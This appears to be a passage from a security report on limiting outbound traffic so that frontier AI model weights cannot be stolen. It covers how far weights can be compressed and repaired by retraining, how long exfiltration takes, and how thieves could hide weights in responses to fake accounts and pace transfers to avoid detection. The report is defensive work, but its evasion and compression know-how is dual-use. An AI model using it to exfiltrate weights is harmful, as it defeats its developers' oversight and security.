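The table of sizes measures savings from 16-bit weights, but the developers of many recent models have already made most of those savings. Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 describes quantization-aware training from the first stage of fine-tuning onward. In such training, the program rounds the weights to 4 bits whenever it runs the model but applies updates to a more precise master copy, so the model learns to work well with rounded weights. *Quantization-Aware Healing* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss with the large majority of its weights in MXFP4. SemiAnalysis' *推理仪表板 / 模型* lists DeepSeek V4 with its experts at 4 bits and most of its other weights at 8.

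Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, like the running example, and its released files take up about 555 GB, according to the Hugging Face model card *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives its size as about 1.4 TB at 4 bits. That figure doesn't include scales or the extra space needed for layers at higher precision. K3 has practically the same number of parameters, so its 1.56 TB is probably a better guide to the size of a working copy of K3.1 Pro.

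Developers may soon do the main part of training at 4 bits as well. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a validation loss of 3.335 for a 20-billion-parameter model trained this way, against 3.328 for ordinary 16-bit training. The 4-bit arithmetic was only simulated, so the experiment can't show whether 4-bit training is faster, but it suggests that the resulting model would perform almost as well.

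The defender of such a model can misjudge S in two ways. Calculating S from the 16-bit size when the servers hold a 4-bit file overstates the exfiltration time by a factor of nearly four. Dividing the size of the 4-bit file by four again understates S. For K3, that would give 390 GB, or 1.1 bits per parameter.

People have tried hard to make K3 smaller, because few can afford a machine with 1.56 TB of memory. The following results are from *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally* (Unsloth, 2026), a guide from a company that publishes compressed models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, with 1 as a perfect score. The last column shows how often the compressed model's first choice for the next token matches the original's.

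| File size | Average bits per parameter | Perplexity | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB (as released) | 4.5 | 1.46 | – |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 1.74 | 90.4% |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 2.13 | 84.1% |
| 649 GB | 1.9 | 2.36 | 81.2% |
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 2.58 | 78.9% |

Unsloth calls the smallest version surprisingly usable. It is 62% smaller than the released file (a factor of 2.6). qtum tested it on Wikipedia text and found that perplexity rose from 1.35 to 1.88. A perplexity of 1.35 is so low that K3 has probably memorized many of the articles, which makes this a poor test of reasoning. At these sizes, quality depends heavily on the quantization method. Unsloth mentions a slightly larger rival version, at 619 GB, with a perplexity of 54.6. When qtum tried a simpler format with about 1 bit per weight, perplexity rose to around 500,000.

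The labels on quantized files can understate their size. The Q2_K version in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF* (2026) uses 2.67 bits per weight, although its name suggests 2, and is only 40% smaller than the original.

The uploader of another *Kimi K3 GGUF* on Hugging Face claims a far greater saving. The file takes up 330 GB, or 0.95 bits per parameter, and its card lists an MMLU score of 79.5%, against 85% for the full model, and no loss on a programming test. The uploader hasn't explained the method. The card names a standard format that needs about 1.56 bits per weight, but K3's experts alone would fill 532 GB in that format, so the method must involve something other than ordinary rounding. If the scores hold up, a further fourfold saving on a 4-bit model is possible after all, so a cautious defender would download the file and test it.

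Other attempts to go well below the released size removed parameters. The makers of the smaller K2.6 cut the model from 555 GB to 422 GB by merging a quarter of its experts. *Quantization-Aware Healing* describes cutting gpt-oss from 120 to 60 billion parameters, after which the model required more training to repair it. Brown and colleagues also rely on retraining to repair copies with fewer than 2 bits per parameter.

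### How many bits a parameter holds

If each parameter held a known amount of information, a defender could calculate a size below which no copy would work. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that amount in *How much do language models memorize?* by training hundreds of small models on random sequences. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict it better than chance by memorizing it. As the researchers added data, the amount each model memorized rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), had earlier estimated about 2 bits, using invented facts about invented subjects. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method with a different set-up and got only 0.78 to 0.83 bits.

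For the example model, these estimates correspond to 450 GB, 250 GB and about 100 GB. The estimate varies more than fourfold with the experiment, so it is not a sound basis for setting a cap.

The estimates imply a strict limit in one case, when a model has memorized random data. Random data can't be compressed, so if a model has memorized 450 GB of it, any copy that can reproduce all of it must be at least 450 GB. But a real model learns from text, which has patterns, and may not fill its capacity. A thief also doesn't need everything the model has memorized, since a copy that had lost obscure facts but could still write software would be valuable. And the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than a frontier model.

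A second line of research suggests that heavily trained models are harder to shrink. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) trained models of several sizes on varying amounts of data and then quantized them. The more data a model was trained on for its size, the more quantization degraded it, and the damage grew exponentially as the number of bits fell. The paper's explanation is that more training packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) fitted a formula to the Pythia models in which the damage grows with the number of training tokens to the power of 0.53. Ten times as much training data would then make the damage about 3.4 times as large. Since developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, this would help defenders.

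*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) disputes that longer training is the cause. Its experiments trained a 160-million-parameter model on between 12 and 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to finish each run properly. The error from 4-bit quantization was about the same regardless of training length. The Pythia results came from snapshots of unfinished runs, in which the learning rate fell as the token count rose, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The paper also found that the damage from 3-bit quantization rose and fell between the later training stages of another model, SmolLM3, and that averaging the weights of two versions reduced it.

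The dispute is about how much quality a copy loses at a given size, and a thief may accept lower quality to get a smaller copy. Neither result gives a size below which a stolen copy becomes worthless. Current 4-bit models show that S is at most about 500 GB for the example model, so the operator with a ten-day response needs the lower cap of 50 GB a day. Allowing for a damaged but still useful 2-bit copy would halve the cap to 25 GB a day.

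## Heavier compression repaired by retraining

Unlike an operator serving a model, a thief doesn't need a copy that works as soon as it loads. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can compress the weights until the model barely works, send out the small copy and retrain it elsewhere. S is then the size of the smallest copy that retraining can repair, which may be well below the size of the smallest copy that works without retraining.

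### The experiment

Ordinary quantization rounds each weight separately. Brown and colleagues used vector quantization, which divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with a close match from a shared list of typical groups. AQLM, a method for serving models cheaply, works on the same principle, but its copies must stay compressed while they run. A thief can instead expand the copy to full precision and retrain every weight.

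The paper tested two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B. It retrained compressed copies of Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1 billion tokens of general text and example conversations, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion tokens in the model's original training. For Qwen2-7B it used only 50 million tokens. The compression factors below are 16 divided by the bits per parameter.

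| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression factor | MMLU, repaired copy | MMLU, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (original: 56.5%) | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B (original: 70.5%) | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

As a control, the researchers gave the same retraining to models with random weights, which scored 25.6% and 27.4% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. Retraining alone therefore taught the models almost nothing that MMLU measures, so the repaired copies' scores come from what survived compression.

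At 1.15 bits the repaired small model lost 1.6 points, while AQLM's copy fell to the level of guessing. The AQLM copies apparently had no comparable retraining, so the gap reflects the retraining as well as the way of compressing. (Anyone who looks up the original table should know that its "low compression" rows are the smallest files, with the fewest bits.)

### The claim of 16 to 100 times

The abstract says that attackers could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 "with minimal trade-offs". The result closest to the lower figure is the 1.15-bit copy of the small model, which is compressed by a factor of 14. Its MMLU score held up well, but it got worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its log loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which raised perplexity by half. At a factor of 28, the copy kept about three-quarters of the original's lead over guessing, which is a real loss but one a thief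 might accept.

The larger model did much worse. Its copy at a factor of 10.5 scored 48.5%, less than the uncompressed Qwen2-1.5B, which anyone can download for free. At a factor of 5 it still lost five points. However, it was retrained on a twentieth as much text despite having nearly five times as many parameters, or roughly a hundredth as much text per parameter. This may explain the low scores, but the experiment can't separate the effect of less retraining from that of model size. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, the repaired copies scored about the same as AQLM's, which suggests that 50 million tokens of retraining achieved very little.

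The upper figure has weaker support. Compression by a factor of 100 leaves 0.16 bits per parameter, but the lowest value in the table is 0.58. An earlier version of the work, Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed compression of only up to 16 times. The later paper adds measurements of weight error, the mean squared difference between the original and compressed weights. For Llama-3-70B, this error stayed very low as compression reached 0.1 bits per parameter, and the paper concludes that compression by a factor of 160 may be possible. It includes no full capability tests of that model, for lack of computing resources.

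Weight error is a poor substitute for those tests. If weights are independent and follow a normal distribution with variance σ<sup>2</sup>, information theory gives the smallest possible error at R bits per weight:

error ≥ σ<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>−2R</sup>.

This error is 6% of the variance at 2 bits per weight and 87% at 0.1 bits, hardly better than the 100% from setting every weight to zero, which takes no bits. The paper's interpretation of the result would require Llama-3-70B's weights to have a great deal of shared structure that a compression program can exploit. A simpler explanation may be that large models tend to have small weights, so the raw error can look tiny even when most of the information has been lost.

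*BitShare* (2026), which compresses models by a different method, found in tests on Llama-3-70B that perplexity had already doubled at 2.91 bits and reached ten times its original value at 1.41. Retraining might undo part of this damage, but a thief's 0.1-bit copy would presumably start from a far worse state.

The same measurements give mixed support to the idea that larger models are easier to compress, which Brown and colleagues also base on weight error. In the Llama-2 family, perplexity doubled at 2.02 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and at 1.61 bits for the 70-billion one. In the Llama-3 family, perplexity doubled with less compression for the larger model, at 2.91 bits compared with 2.30 for the 8-billion-parameter model, although the larger model then degraded more slowly.

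Brown and colleagues also compressed and retrained small models from the Pythia family. According to the paper's text, quality starts to fall steeply at around 0.1 bits, but the caption of the relevant graph gives 0.5 to 0.6 bits for the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. The caption's range fits the rest of the evidence better.

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. *Aggressive Compression Model Theft*, an entry in the security company Promptfoo's catalogue of attacks, says that reproduction "is not documented".

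### Short answers recover before long reasoning

Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU miss much of the damage that compression does to long reasoning, where small errors build up because each token depends on the ones before it. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed four models of up to 4 billion parameters to 2.79 and 1.88 bits and retrained them to imitate the originals on a fixed set of texts. On average, the copies recovered 82% of the originals' performance on short questions but only 35% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Many copies got stuck in loops, and one ended 70% of its MATH-500 answers in repeated phrases, compared with 12% for the original.

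A larger model showed the same pattern. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a 2-bit copy of Qwen3-32B looked intact on school arithmetic and simple science questions, which are easy for the model, but often failed to finish its reasoning on MATH-500 and on graduate-level science.

Brown and colleagues also retrained on fixed texts, and they did not use the original model as a teacher, so their repaired copies would probably do worse at long tasks than the MMLU scores suggest.

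Better retraining helps a lot, though. In a second stage, Chen and colleagues had the copies write their own solutions, while the original model scored each token and a program checked the results. Within only a few hundred training steps, this raised the average recovery from 35% to 70% on MATH-500 and from 66% to 91% on HumanEval, a programming test. *Right On Q* (2026) also trained compressed models on their own output, after which a 3-bit copy of a 4-billion-parameter model stopped repeating itself on math competition problems.

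A thief could follow only part of this recipe, because the original model is still in the developer's data centre. The thief could check answers automatically, which doesn't require the original, and could collect text from the public service. But text carries less information than the original's probabilities for every possible next token.

Frontier models also go through long post-training after the main training run, much of it reinforcement learning on tasks that their developers keep private. Retraining on public text and conversations, which can't replace those tasks, would restore the resulting skills only to the extent that the compressed copy still contained them. Published experiments give little evidence of how much that would be. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) covers models trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning, but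 the largest has 4 billion parameters.

### Trillion-parameter models

The best evidence on very large mixture-of-experts models comes from compression without retraining. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) compressed most of the expert weights in two versions of Kimi K2, each with about a trillion parameters, to 2.13 bits per weight, including scales. The method rounds each weight so that each expert's output on sample text stays close to the original.

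The first version, K2.5, fell from 89.3% to 76.6% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, but held up on mathematics and programming. The researchers suspected this was because the sample text was mostly mathematics and code. With a broader sample, K2.6 fell only from 87.2% to 83.2% on GPQA Diamond and from 90.0% to 87.8% on competition mathematics. For K2.6, they reported only the three tests that ran reliably, so the results are incomplete. Even so, these are hard reasoning tests on a model of the running example's size, and most 2-bit methods do far more damage. With some layers left at higher precision, such a copy would take up roughly 300 GB, a compression factor of nearly 7.

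Removing weights can save a similar amount of space. Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, dropped half of K2.5's expert weights and kept the rest at 4 bits. The model retained 96% of its average accuracy on six tests. Storage takes at least 2.5 bits per original weight, including scales and a record of which weights remain.

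Below 2 bits, the quality of a smaller mixture-of-experts model fell quickly. In *BitsMoE*, Zhao, Teng and colleagues (2026) measured 78.8% on MMLU for the original Qwen3-30B-A3B, 64.4% at 2.0 bits and 48.2% at 1.6. Its score on school arithmetic fell from 83.5% to 71.0% and then 54.1%. The compressed copies were not retrained, so a thief could probably improve on these scores.

### What the repair would cost

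Retraining takes about as much compute per token as the original training, but nobody knows how many tokens a frontier model would need. Two ways of extrapolating from the Qwen2-1.5B experiment give very different estimates for the trillion-parameter example.

If the thief needs the same fraction of the original training text, 0.014%, a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek-V3, would need about 2 billion tokens of retraining. That would cost roughly $11,000 if the original run cost $78 million, RAND's figure for GPT-4. If the thief instead needs the same number of tokens per parameter, retraining would take about 670 billion tokens, or 4.5% of the original run, and cost about $3.5 million. A government or a rival company could afford either amount.

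A mixture-of-experts model may need the larger budget. K2.5 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so an average expert weight is used for only about 3% of the retraining text. Dadgarnia and colleagues similarly note that sample text may not cover some experts sufficiently.

The thief also needs hardware to retrain the model. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training the example model takes 16 TB of fast memory, or 200 processors with 80 GB each. This excludes most criminals, but not the states and large companies with the strongest reasons to steal a frontier model.

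Compressing the weights takes much less processor time. According to Samsung Research's *NanoQuant*, one H100 processor can shrink a 70-billion-parameter model by a factor of 24 in 13 hours. If the time grows in proportion to size, the example model would take about 190 processor-hours. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a defender might notice this work on a compromised server.

### Compression below one bit

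Researchers outside security are also pushing below one bit per weight, to fit models onto phones and other small devices. *LittleBit* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) approximates each weight matrix by the product of two narrower matrices that contain only +1 and −1, plus some scales, and then retrains the result with the original model as teacher. Llama2-13B's average score on seven common-sense tests fell from 64.8% to 48.0% at 0.55 bits per weight and 45.9% at 0.3 bits. Guessing would score about 36%, so both compressed versions lost well over half of the original's lead over guessing. The paper describes a "cliff" between 0.3 and 0.1 bits.

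Here too, the nominal bit rate overstates the saving. Reducing every weight from 16 bits to 0.1 would shrink the files by a factor of 160, but the Llama-2 files shrank by a factor of 21 for the smallest model and 70 for the largest, because some layers stay at 16 bits. A thief could compress those layers as well, with some further loss of quality.

Methods in this range are still improving. Samsung Research's *LittleBit-2*, presented in 2026, traces some of the original method's losses to a poor starting point for the retraining.

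Such small copies could still have room for a lot of factual knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), the source of Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter, estimates that English Wikipedia and textbooks together contain under 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 GB. A half-bit copy of the example model would be 62.5 GB, about 36 times as large. Today's compression methods can't select which knowledge to keep that precisely, but a defender can't rely on lack of space to make the copy worthless.

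### Training weights to resist compression

A developer could try to make the weights harder to shrink. Vector quantization works better when rows of a weight matrix resemble each other, because the typical groups then fit more of them. Brown and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with an added penalty for such resemblance:

penalty = Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> c<sub>ij</sub><sup>2</sup>,

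where c<sub>ij</sub> is the covariance between rows i and j. The optimizer then looks for weights that predict text as well as before but whose rows vary independently.

This made the weights 3% to 10% harder to compress, most consistently at the lowest bit rates. The result is noisy and again based on weight error, so it doesn't establish how much harder a working copy would be to steal. Even a 10% increase in size would only enlarge a 250 GB copy to 275 GB. An operator that needs ten days to respond could then raise its egress cap from 25 to 27.5 GB a day.

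Developers also have a strong reason to make weights easier to compress. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work well at 4 bits because small weights are cheaper to serve, and that saving is far larger than the gain from this defence. It is the only one of the paper's three defences meant to make the stolen copy larger, and it is too weak to affect the choice of an egress cap. The other two are watermarks and weights that keep changing.

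### Compression factors to plan with

A reasonable planning range is 4, 8 and 32, measured from the 16-bit weights. For the example model and a ten-day response, this gives:

| Compression factor | Bits per parameter | Size of the copy | Cap must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (low) | 4 | 500 GB | 50 GB a day |
| 8 (middle) | 2 | 250 GB | 25 GB a day |
| 32 (high) | 0.5 | 62.5 GB | 6.25 GB a day |

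Compressing a model by the low factor requires no retraining and almost no skill, and many developers already serve their models at this size. Defenders should therefore assume that a thief can compress the weights at least this much.

The middle factor is the best current estimate for a capable thief who wants a frontier model that can still reason. The Kimi K2 results come close to that factor without retraining, and retraining should make up the small difference. Published versions of Kimi K3 at about 2 bits are also usable, though noticeably damaged.

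The high factor is for a defender who faces a state or expects the limit to stay in place for years. It is slightly higher than the strongest compression that Brown and colleagues tested for its effect on capability, which was 28 times on a small model, and it matches the factor they assume in estimating exfiltration times. Nobody has shown that a frontier model compressed this much would keep its reasoning ability. But the thief can spend millions on repair, methods are improving, and one unexplained version of K3 is already claimed to score well at a factor of 17.

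Compressing the weights by a factor of 100 would shrink the copy to 20 GB and require an egress cap below 2 GB a day. The evidence doesn't justify cutting off customers to meet that cap. But a model still in training or internal testing sends out little traffic, so the cap may have almost no downside there.

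## Calculating how long exfiltration takes

The exfiltration time is the size of the stolen copy divided by the outbound rate the thief can use. If the copy has S bytes and the usable rate is u bits per second, the time t in seconds is

t = 8 × S ÷ u.

For the one-trillion-parameter example, this gives:

| Copy | 10 Gbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint, 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 31 hours | 13 days | 140 days |
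| 16-bit weights, 2 TB | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours | 20 days |
| 4-bit copy, 500 GB | 7 minutes | 67 minutes | 11 hours | 5 days |

At 10 Gbit/s, an attacker would probably finish transferring the 4-bit copy before anyone investigated the alarm. A cap of 100 GB a day, about a thousandth of that speed, would extend the transfer to five days. But a copy compressed by a factor of 32 (62.5 GB) would take only 15 hours under the same cap. Packet headers and retransmissions slow real transfers slightly, but a defender can ignore the difference.

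The usable rate is harder to estimate than the size. With a cap of 110 GB a day and 100 GB of daily customer traffic, stealing the 4-bit copy takes 50 days if the thief uses only the spare capacity, and four and a half days if the thief uses the whole cap and displaces customer traffic. Customers would complain, but a slow service has many possible causes, so the operator may take a while to suspect theft.

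### A budget set as a share of the weights

A developer can also state the limit as a percentage of the weights, as RAND does in its recommendations. Let W be the size of the 16-bit weights, f the fraction of W that may leave in a year, and c the weight compression factor. The thief needs W ÷ c bytes and can take f × W a year, so the theft takes

(W ÷ c) ÷ (f × W) = 1 ÷ (f × c) years.

W cancels out, so the result holds for a model of any size.

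| Weight compression factor | 1% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 years | 5 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 2 years |
| 14 | 7.1 years | 17 months |
| 100 | 1 year | 73 days |

The factors of 14 and 100 come from Brown and colleagues, who tested a model's capability at 14 but not at 100.

These budgets are very small. For the example model, the 1% budget is 20 GB a year, or 55 MB a day. The 5% budget is 100 GB a year, as much as the example's public service sends in a day.

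The formula also assumes that the allowance becomes available evenly through the year. If it instead resets on 1 January, a thief can use one year's allowance on 31 December and the next year's the following day. With a 5% budget and a compression factor of 10, two allowances are enough for a whole copy, so the theft takes two days rather than the two years in the table. At a factor of 100, one allowance is enough under either budget, so the thief doesn't have to wait. To get the times in the table, a defender has to enforce the budget in small daily portions.

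### The chance of escaping detection

If the defender catches the thief on any given day with probability p, the thief survives the first day with probability 1 − p, the first two with (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>, and the whole theft with

chance of success = (1 − p)<sup>t</sup>,

where t is now in days. With p at 0.1%, a thief has a 90% chance of lasting 100 days and a 50% chance of lasting 693.

Security companies publish the median time to detection, M, rather than a daily probability. The same formula in terms of M is

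chance of success = 2<sup>−t ÷ M</sup>.

If the theft takes as long as the median time to detection, M days, the thief has an even chance of finishing before being detected. Each additional M days halves that chance.

### Estimates for a model like GPT-4

Brown and colleagues used this detection formula to estimate the risk for a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters, which is what they assumed for GPT-4. Its weights total 2.88 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, or 3.6 TB. In their scenario, the defender inspects all outgoing traffic for unexpected formats, so the thief can't open a separate connection. Instead, the thief sets up fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them.

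In the text-only case, each user receives ten pages a day, which the paper counts as 5,000 words and 240,000 bits. It assumes that the thief controls 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and that hidden data can make up a tenth of what those accounts receive. The usable rate is then

240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits a day,

or 600 MB. The uncompressed weights would take 6,000 days, more than 16 years. Compressing them by a factor of 32 reduces this to about 188 days. At a detection probability of 0.1% a day, the thief's chance of success rises from 0.25% to 83%.

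The paper's other cases add one 1.5 MB image per user per day, then half an hour of audio, then half an hour of video. The results below all use the same accounts, hidden share and detection probability.

| Service sends | Usable per day | Time, uncompressed | Success | Time, compressed 32-fold | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 600 MB | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and images | 30.6 GB | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
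| Text, images and voice | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | 99.98% |
| All of these and video | 23.1 TB | 3.7 hours | 99.98% | 7 minutes | over 99.99% |

One image has as many bits as 500 pages of text. Adding a single image per user per day therefore shortens the theft by a factor of 51, more than the compression does. Once the service sends images, the thief is likely to succeed even without compressing anything.

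### How far to trust the estimates

The long times in the text-only case depend mostly on the assumption that the thief can use only a tenth of the output of 0.2% of the users, or 0.02% of everything the service sends. The whole service would send 3 TB of text a day, and a thief who could use all of it could take the uncompressed weights in 29 hours and the compressed copy in 54 minutes. The long times therefore assume that traffic inspection and fake-account detection slow the theft by a factor of 5,000. A defender who hasn't tested those controls should calculate with the full cap.

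The inputs are rough guesses, as Brown and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call the detection probability "highly situational". The limit of 200,000 accounts is their estimate of how many a thief could run before the activity became obvious. With 2,000 accounts instead, the compressed text-only theft would take 51 years.

The paper's assumption of 5,000 words per user per day is also doubtful. The paper cites a February 2024 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which is 1,000 words for each of 100 million users. At that rate, stealing the compressed weights would take 938 days, and the chance of success would fall from 83% to 39%. But people now use models to write whole programs, so 5,000 words a day may be too low for a current service.

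A more basic problem, which the paper lists among its limitations, is that the detection probability stays the same however fast the thief works. Under the formula, the thief should therefore always send as much as possible as early as possible. A defender who watches traffic volumes would hope that sending data faster makes detection more likely.

Suppose the daily probability of detection is 0.1% plus 0.1% times the square of the rate in gigabytes a day. Sending the compressed copy (112.5 GB) at the text-and-images rate of 30.6 GB a day would then carry a 94% risk of detection each day, and the thief would almost certainly fail. The best rate would be 1 GB a day, which takes 112 days and succeeds 80% of the time. A slower rate would lower the chance of success, because the constant 0.1% risk would apply on more days. These numbers are invented, but any defence that reacts strongly to volume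 will push a careful thief towards some moderate speed. The defender therefore can't assume that the thief will use the whole cap, and has to watch for small flows as well.

Real defences don't always react to the volume of data leaving a network. Yee reports in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that a hacker claims to have taken more than 10 petabytes from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin over about six months. That would be an average of 5 Gbit/s, enough to transfer the example's 2 TB of weights in under an hour. Experts who looked at samples of the data thought they were genuine, though CNN could not verify the hacker's account. One of them, Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne, told Yee that the thief had spread the transfer over many servers, so that no single destination received a conspicuous amount. The centre also has 6,000 clients,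 so it presumably sends out a lot of data anyway.

The formula also assumes that the chance of detection each day is independent of the days before, but a thief whom the defender's tools miss today will probably go undetected tomorrow too. The Straits Times' *Bulgaria uncovers five-year cyberespionage operation* (2026) describes such a case. Starting in 2021, hackers downloaded more than 130 GB of documents from Bulgarian government systems. The government noticed only in August 2026, after installing a new monitoring system. The hackers averaged around 70 MB a day, slightly above the example's 1% budget and well below its 5% budget. At that rate, the 4-bit copy would take 19 years to steal, but the 62.5 GB copy would take less than two and a half.

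Suppose half of all thieves are invisible in this way and the defender has a 1% chance each day of catching each of the others. A theft lasting 188 days succeeds 58% of the time, and one lasting 6,000 days still succeeds 50% of the time. Beyond a certain point, lowering the cap barely raises the chance of catching a thief unless the defender also finds new methods of detection.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

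Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins, publishes the best-known figures on dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and discovery. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the company's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before.

That figure is too optimistic for weight theft. In 14% of cases the victims learned of the break-in from the attackers, mostly ransomware gangs demanding payment, whereas someone stealing weights has good reason to keep quiet. Mandiant found a median of 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got remote IT jobs under false pretences. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers lasting hidden access, went unnoticed for 393 days on average. According to Mandiant's announcement of *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), attackers install it on network equipment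 such as VPN devices and routers, which usually can't run security software.

A median time to detection of 122 days corresponds to a detection probability of 0.57% a day, nearly six times the figure that Brown and colleagues chose. At this higher probability, theft of compressed weights in their text-only scenario succeeds 34% of the time instead of 83%. Theft of compressed weights from a service with images still succeeds 98% of the time, because it takes less than four days.

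Dwell time is only a rough substitute for T, the time from the first stolen byte to the moment somebody cuts the connection. Dwell time runs from the break-in, which may come weeks before the intruder reaches the weights, to discovery, when the connection may still be open. Mandiant can only count intrusions that were eventually discovered, so its published figures are too short. An AI company that closely watches one small protected zone should detect an intruder sooner than the average victim does, but there are no public figures on how much sooner.

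Taking 122 days as the median anyway, the second detection formula gives the cap that a defender of the example model would need:

| Thief's chance of success | Exfiltration time needed | Cap for a 500 GB copy | Cap for a 250 GB copy | Cap for a 62.5 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 122 days | 4.1 GB a day | 2.0 GB a day | 510 MB a day |
| 10% | 405 days | 1.2 GB a day | 620 MB a day | 150 MB a day |
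| 1% | 811 days | 620 MB a day | 310 MB a day | 77 MB a day |

A service that has to send 100 GB a day is far above these caps, so it has to detect thieves much faster. At that rate, the 4-bit copy takes five days to steal. To hold the thief's chance of success to 10%, the operator would need a 37% chance each day of finding and cutting off the thief, which means a median time to cutoff of a day and a half.

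A slow theft can also last longer than the operator keeps traffic logs. Mandiant warns that the usual 90 days of logs are too short for investigating long intrusions. An operator who discovers a theft on its 122nd day and has 90 days of traffic records can't tell how much data was taken in the first month. Daily totals of outgoing bytes take up almost no space, so operators have little reason to delete them while the model is still worth stealing.

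### How long a stolen model stays valuable

If the theft takes longer than the model stays valuable, the thief gains little even if nobody notices. The model's useful life is therefore a good second benchmark for exfiltration time, especially for defenders who doubt their ability to detect a theft.

The value of a stolen model falls sharply once anyone can download an equally good one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far each open model lagged by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open models were similarly far behind on the day of their release, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

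The research group Epoch AI, using its own combined measure of capability, found that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is longer for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model at hacking, GLM-5.3, had only reached the level of closed models from six to seven months before. A thief interested in cyberattacks would therefore have more time to exfiltrate the weights before open models caught up.

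Developers replace their own models at about the same pace. Epoch AI puts the lifetime of OpenAI's GPT-5 at four months, which was probably too short for OpenAI to earn back what it spent developing the model.

Every exfiltration time in the 1% column of the budget table is longer than seven months, the longest of these figures for useful life. In the 5% column, only the unproven factor of 100 gives a shorter time. At a factor of 32, exfiltration under a 5% budget takes seven and a half months, barely longer than the useful life. Protecting the example model for seven months requires a daily cap below 2.4 GB if the copy is 500 GB, or below 300 MB if it is 62.5 GB.

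The useful life may be longer than these gaps suggest. The gaps are measured from the closed model's public release, but its weights exist earlier, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a thief who gets in at the start has three more months. The gaps also depend on a few companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to give away their best models. If they stopped, a stolen model could keep its value for years.

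A model can be dangerous without being the best available. A criminal who steals one that can help with cyberattacks can still use it after better models appear. But once an equally capable model is free to download, stopping the theft prevents little harm.

A thief who takes too long may also have to start again if the developer replaces the model and deletes the old weights from its servers. If the new model is a further-trained copy of the old one, though, some of the weights the thief has already sent out may still be useful.

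## The limits RAND recommends and what they imply

The best-known egress limits come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in May 2024. RAND suggests limiting the output of researchers' own code to about 1% of the size of the weights per year, and the combined output of all network connections to about 5%. It also suggests a limit of 50 GB per month for the most secure networks. These limits are reasonable starting points, but some of RAND's worked examples allow far more data out than its rules do, so a defender should redo the arithmetic before adopting them.

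### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND used these interviews and published cases to list 38 ways to steal weights, such as bribing an employee or exploiting an unpatched flaw, and to estimate which attackers could carry out each one.

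It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and listed measures for each level. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

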